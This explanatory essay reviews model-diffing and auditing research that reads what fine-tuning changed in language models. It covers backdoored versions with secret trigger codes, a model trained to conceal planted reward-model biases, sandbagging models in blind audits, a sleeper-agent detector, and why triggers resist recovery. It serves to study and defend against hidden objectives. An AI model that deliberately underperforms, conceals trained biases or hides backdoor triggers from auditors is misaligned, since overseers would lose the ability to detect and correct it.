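A fine-tuned model's activations can reveal the subject of its training even while it reads unrelated text, as Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text. At the middle layer, it subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, then averages over the samples:

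δ̄_j = (1/10,000) Σ_x [ h_tuned,j(x) − h_original,j(x) ]

Here j is the token's position and x is a text. Suppose the differences for three texts are (1.1, 0.4), (0.9, −0.5) and (1.0, 0.1). Their average is (1.0, 0). The second number cancelled out because it depended on the text, while the first remained because fine-tuning shifted it by about 1 regardless of the text.

A real average has thousands of numbers, so the researchers used Patchscope to turn it into words. They gave the model a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word again, inserted the average into the activations at the last token, and recorded what the model predicted next. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the leading tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". At the most informative position, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens related to the training subject across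 the organisms. A simpler technique, the Logit Lens, which uses the model's final layer to convert the average directly into token scores, gave weaker results.

The average also works as a steering vector. The researchers added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered 20 ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model that had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers responded with a "cozy cat coffee".

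They tested the lens on 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game and one expressed a love of cats. An agent running on GPT-5 tried to work out what each organism had learned, and another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5. In the table, a grade of at least 2 counts as finding the broad objective and a grade of at least 4 as finding details.

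| What the agent had | Prompts it could send to both models | Broad objective | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Results from the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the lens, the agent did more than twice as well on the broad objective and about 30 times as well on details. The second ratio is unreliable because the agent's success rate on details without the lens was only one per cent. That is less than one of the 33 organisms, so the figure presumably counts each of the five repeated runs separately, which would make it about two successes in 165. The standard for identifying a broad objective was also low. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent only had to name the subject, and for a model that gave bad medical advice, it could name either the subject or the fact that the advice was bad. The lens was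 much better at showing what the training was about than what the model had learned to say.

### Why narrow training is easy to read

Minder and colleagues suspect that they were detecting overfitting. Every document in a fine-tuning set about cakes concerns cakes, so a model can lower its loss by leaning towards that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ̄ with the same part of the original model's:

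h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_tuned, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

If δ̄ is (1, 0), the original activations are (2, 5) and the fine-tuned ones are (3, 6), the result is (2, 6). This removes the shift along δ̄ and keeps the change in the second coordinate.

In all three models tested, this raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents, so the shift had been helping the models predict those documents. In two of them it lowered the loss on ordinary text, as expected if the shift was overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, did slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing other directions had a similar effect.

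Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. The researchers added samples of web text to a fixed set of 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding only 4,000 samples weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting, and with 80,000, the steered answers were hardly more like the training documents than unsteered ones. In a small Llama model, 4,000 samples were enough to remove the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less firmly. This trade-off was much smaller in the other models, so a model can learn a fact without a trace that is readable with the lens.

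Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. The narrow subject still stood out when the researchers compared an organism with the pretrained model from before its chat training, although the difference also included everything chat training changed. They warn that such organisms may be poor stand-ins for normal post-training. The warning also applies to the Delta-Crosscoder, because its ten test organisms belong to the same four types.

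### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning favours

*Diff Mining* uses logits instead of activations. Suppose fine-tuning on cake documents raises the logit of "cake" by 2 in the middle of a sentence about football. If other logits stay the same, the token becomes about seven times as likely, but if its probability started at one in a million, it would still almost never appear in a sampled answer. Amplifying the logit difference might make it appear, but perhaps only at a strength that makes the text incoherent. Kocher, West and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the logits without generating text.

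Their method has two steps. It first calculates how much fine-tuning raised the logit ℓ of every token v in each context x, a context being the beginning of some ordinary text:

Δ_v(x) = ℓ_tuned,v(x) − ℓ_original,v(x)

It then lists the K tokens with the largest increases in each context and counts how many lists each token appears in:

s(v) = Σ_x 1[ v is among the K largest values of Δ(x) ]

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The suggested settings are 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions in each and K = 100, which gives 30,000 lists. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a given token would appear in 0.1 per cent of the lists by chance. Both models must use the same tokens, but the inspector doesn't need their weights or activations.

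Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on versions of Qwen3 1.7B that had learned false facts about cakes. The training data ranged from cake documents alone to a mix with two parts ordinary text for each part cake documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and an agent given those tokens earned better grades. This is good evidence that mixing in ordinary text doesn't completely hide what a model has learned. But the comparison covered one subject in one model family, and it used the Logit Lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, which is weaker than the Patchscope version.

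Even the most diluted mix was narrow, since a third of its documents were about the false facts. Many of the prompt groups in Olmo 3's preference data each made up only about one in a thousand examples.

A single list of tokens can also run several changes together. To separate them, the researchers put the largest logit increases into a matrix M, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and approximated it as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

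M ≈ W H

Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each group in each context. For a model with false beliefs about both cakes and comments in Python code, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained words about code. A third consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capitals, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents.

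The hardest test used a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted biases. Its makers had taught it false beliefs about what reward models prefer, for example that they favour chocolate in recipes even where it makes no sense. They had then trained it to conceal these biases. One pass over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "AI" appeared in about 60 per cent of the lists, "Kotlin" (a programming language) in 14.9 per cent and " chocolate" in 12.5 per cent. Multilingual text also raised colour words, matching a bias about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems raised "odds", matching a bias about how to write probabilities.

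However, the researchers matched the tokens to a list of biases they already had. An auditor without such a list who saw "chocolate" would not know whether the model adds it to recipes, warns against it or writes about it more often. The token "math" matched a bias towards telling users that mathematics can be difficult, which few people would guess from the word. The top 52 tokens also included digits and words such as "for" and "and". Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as a first pass, which seems right, because an auditor can use the results to decide what to test next.

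### Training a model to describe its own change

An auditor would rather have a sentence than a list of tokens. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to supply one. They made thousands of fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known change, and then trained a single low-rank adapter, A, that makes any of these versions answer a question about what changed. Training minimises

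(1/n) Σ_i loss( y_i | q, W + ΔW_i + A )

where W + ΔW_i are the weights of version i, q is the question and y_i is the correct answer. If the adapter has learned something general, adding it to a new version should produce a correct description of that version's change.

In one experiment, each version had a favourite topic that it mentioned only when the prompt began with a secret code. A version might compare language models to basketball stars after the right code and answer normally after the wrong one. The researchers made 4,760 such versions, trained the adapter on 4,660 and tested it on the other 100, asking "What topic were you trained on?" In a second experiment, each version trained on 100 invented news stories about one event, and the adapter had to produce the headline. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the averages were:

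| | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The topic score is impressive because the inspector didn't supply the code. When the same model was asked 20 ordinary questions without the code, the score was only 1.38. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, although its training included no such triggers, so it had not simply memorised what the codes look like.

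But neither adapter could do the other's task. An adapter answers fluently whether or not it was trained on that kind of change, so an auditor can't trust the answer without testing the model. Goel and colleagues think larger and more varied training sets might help. They also point out that the adapter may interfere with the change it is meant to describe.

The method failed to find triggers. Adapters trained to report the three-digit code instead of the topic got 0 of 100 right for each of five models, while guessing would get about one in a thousand right. Goel and colleagues suggest that a trigger may be harder to recover than a behaviour, and compare the problem to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. The code shows that the program sometimes prints "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so could take an impractically long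 search. Knowing that a model has a hidden behaviour is enough for a developer to stop a release, but fixing the behaviour may require the trigger.

### Rebuilding a change from named parts

These methods produce descriptions but don't measure how much the descriptions leave out. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) address this with constructive diffing in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They use a few named parts to try to rebuild what training added to a model, then measure how much of the performance gain this recovers.

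They studied "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before answering. A sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features sorted the sentences of that reasoning into categories, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. For each category, the researchers trained a steering vector that makes the original model do that kind of reasoning. They then combined the two models:

1. The original model writes the answer, while the thinking model also predicts each next token.
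2. If the two predictions agree, the program uses that token.
3. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the thinking model's activations and picks a category.
4. The program adds that category's vector to the original model's activations, at a strength set by a small network, and the original model chooses the token.

The share of the improvement that returns is

recovery = (hybrid accuracy − original accuracy) / (thinking accuracy − original accuracy)

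One 32B model trained by reinforcement learning improved from 69.5 to 97.2 per cent accuracy on school mathematics problems. Its hybrid scored 95.5 per cent, recovering about 94 per cent of the gain. A distilled model of the same size reached 97.6 per cent from almost the same starting point, but its hybrid scored only 78.4 per cent, recovering about 32 per cent of the gain.

Across three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76 per cent of the improvement for four models trained by reinforcement learning, with steering affecting only 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. For four distilled models, the paper gives 11 per cent, although its own scores give an average of about 8 per cent across the three benchmarks.

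Control experiments on two of those models suggest that the named parts matter. The full method recovered about 77 per cent. Choosing categories at random reduced this to 20–28 per cent, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the hybrid worse than the original model.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already had, while distillation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for distillation could instead mean that their procedure failed to find the right vectors. The high figure for reinforcement learning also needs careful interpretation, because the hybrid consults the thinking model at every token to decide whether and how to steer. What reinforcement learning is supposed to have taught therefore remains inside a model that nobody has explained. Recovery measures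 how well the named parts reproduce the benefit of training when something else decides when to use them. It covers only accuracy in mathematics, so a change in the model's honesty or refusals would not affect it.

### Several descriptions of one change

Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that a description is the right one. Suppose a stage moves a model's activations by (2, 2). A dictionary with a feature along (1, 1) can describe this exactly as one feature with strength 2, while a dictionary with features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs two, each with strength 2. If all three features are available, the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's strength by its length, is lower for the single feature (2 × √2, or about 2.8) than for the pair (2 + 2 = 4). The method therefore selects the single feature, but this may not match the way the model computes.

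Venhoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which large sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Their own autoencoder was much more consistent, with 93 per cent of features matching between runs, but it had only 15 features. A small set of features gives stable descriptions but less detail. Features may also be the wrong unit for some concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internals, mentions evidence that some concepts correspond to curved surfaces in a model's activations, which no single direction can represent.

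A feature can have an accurate label and still have no effect. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for confessing past faults that appears only in a fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model may not use it, and the original model may be able to confess without it. Fine-tuning can also rotate a feature's direction, and dictionary methods can't distinguish this from a new feature. The survey recommends treating every feature that seems specific to one model as a hypothesis, even when a crosscoder avoids the known artefacts of the sparsity penalty.

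Steering is better evidence than a label, but the added vector may affect several features at once, or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. Researchers learn more by also removing the feature and checking whether the behaviour stops where it would normally occur.

A real difference may also be harmless or misleading. The fragments in capitals that Diff Mining found in the cake and code model came from document headings. Adding ordinary web text to the training mix often made pornographic tokens more prominent. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contained such language, or that more training on it undid some of the model's earlier restraint. An auditor who didn't know about the web text might have spent days looking for a planted sexual behaviour.

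A developer can sometimes detect a learned change without fully explaining it. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for a sleeper agent that needs neither the trigger nor any example of the bad behaviour. It averages the model's activations over a few exchanges in which the assistant says it is doing something dangerous, subtracts the average over matching exchanges in which it denies this, and measures how far new activations extend along the resulting direction. It scored inputs with the trigger higher than inputs without it more than 99 per cent of the time. That would make it a good alarm, but it doesn't show how the backdoor works. Its accuracy may also depend on how sharply this model's training separated the two kinds of input.

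### Audits without the answers

Blind audits are a harder test because the auditors don't know what the model's makers planted. *Diff Mining* summarises two. In one, teams tried to uncover the 52 biases about reward models, and some failed even after tens of hours of work. In the other, auditors examined five models, of which two deliberately underperformed on certain tasks (sandbagging) and three were harmless decoys. The auditors had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which benchmarks, and they classified only one of the five correctly. Random guessing would have classified 2.5 models correctly on average, but it would not have identified the benchmarks.

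Diff Mining's success with the biases can't be compared directly with the teams' results. Kocher and colleagues had the list of biases when they judged the tokens. They also had the original model, which the auditing game withheld, as Goel and colleagues point out. A developer auditing its own fine-tuning would also have both checkpoints, so the test is realistic in that respect. But it doesn't show that an auditor without the list could have turned the tokens into correct findings.

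The tests of the Activation Difference Lens and of self-description had no comparable decoys. All 33 organisms and all the test versions in the adapter experiments had a planted change, so the scores don't show how often an agent or an adapter would report a hidden objective in a model that has none.

### A benchmark for ordinary post-training

A better benchmark would hide small changes inside normal training. Ai2's open data and recipes for Olmo 3 would make this possible. The organisers could repeat Olmo 3's post-training many times and, in some runs, alter 0.1 to 5 per cent of the preference pairs or add a small error to a reward. Some alterations would be harmful, such as rewarding agreement with false statements, and some harmless, such as favouring tables. Other runs would use the normal data with a new random seed.

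Auditing teams would receive the checkpoints from before and after each stage, without knowing which runs the organisers had altered. Some teams would see only outputs, some would also see logits, and others would have the weights and activations. All would have the same time and computing budget. The output-only teams would be needed to test whether reading a model's internals adds anything to having a language model compare the checkpoints' answers, which is a simple and strong baseline.

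Each team would submit a written description of what changed. The organisers would give it to people who had never used the models and ask them to predict how the two checkpoints would differ on several hundred new prompts. Some prompts would concern the altered subject and others would come from ordinary users. Predictions made with a description of an unrelated run would serve as the control. This would test whether a description is true and useful without requiring agreement on the right features. To test completeness, the organisers would count how many of the differences found by any team, or by their own tests, each description covered.

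Unaltered runs need the same care, because normal post-training changes a model in many ways. A team that says a model uses more tables after an unaltered run may be right, so a claim should count as a false alarm only if its predictions fail. To show that a method's false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent, the organisers would need about 60 unaltered runs with no false alarms.

If teams with access to internals did clearly better when the alteration affected 0.1 per cent of examples, developers would have good reason to use these methods before a release. If those teams had an advantage only at 5 per cent, success on narrow model organisms would be a poor guide to how well the methods work on commercial models. The organisers could limit the cost by starting every run from the same checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and repeating only preference training. They could then test the most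 promising methods on a smaller number of full runs.
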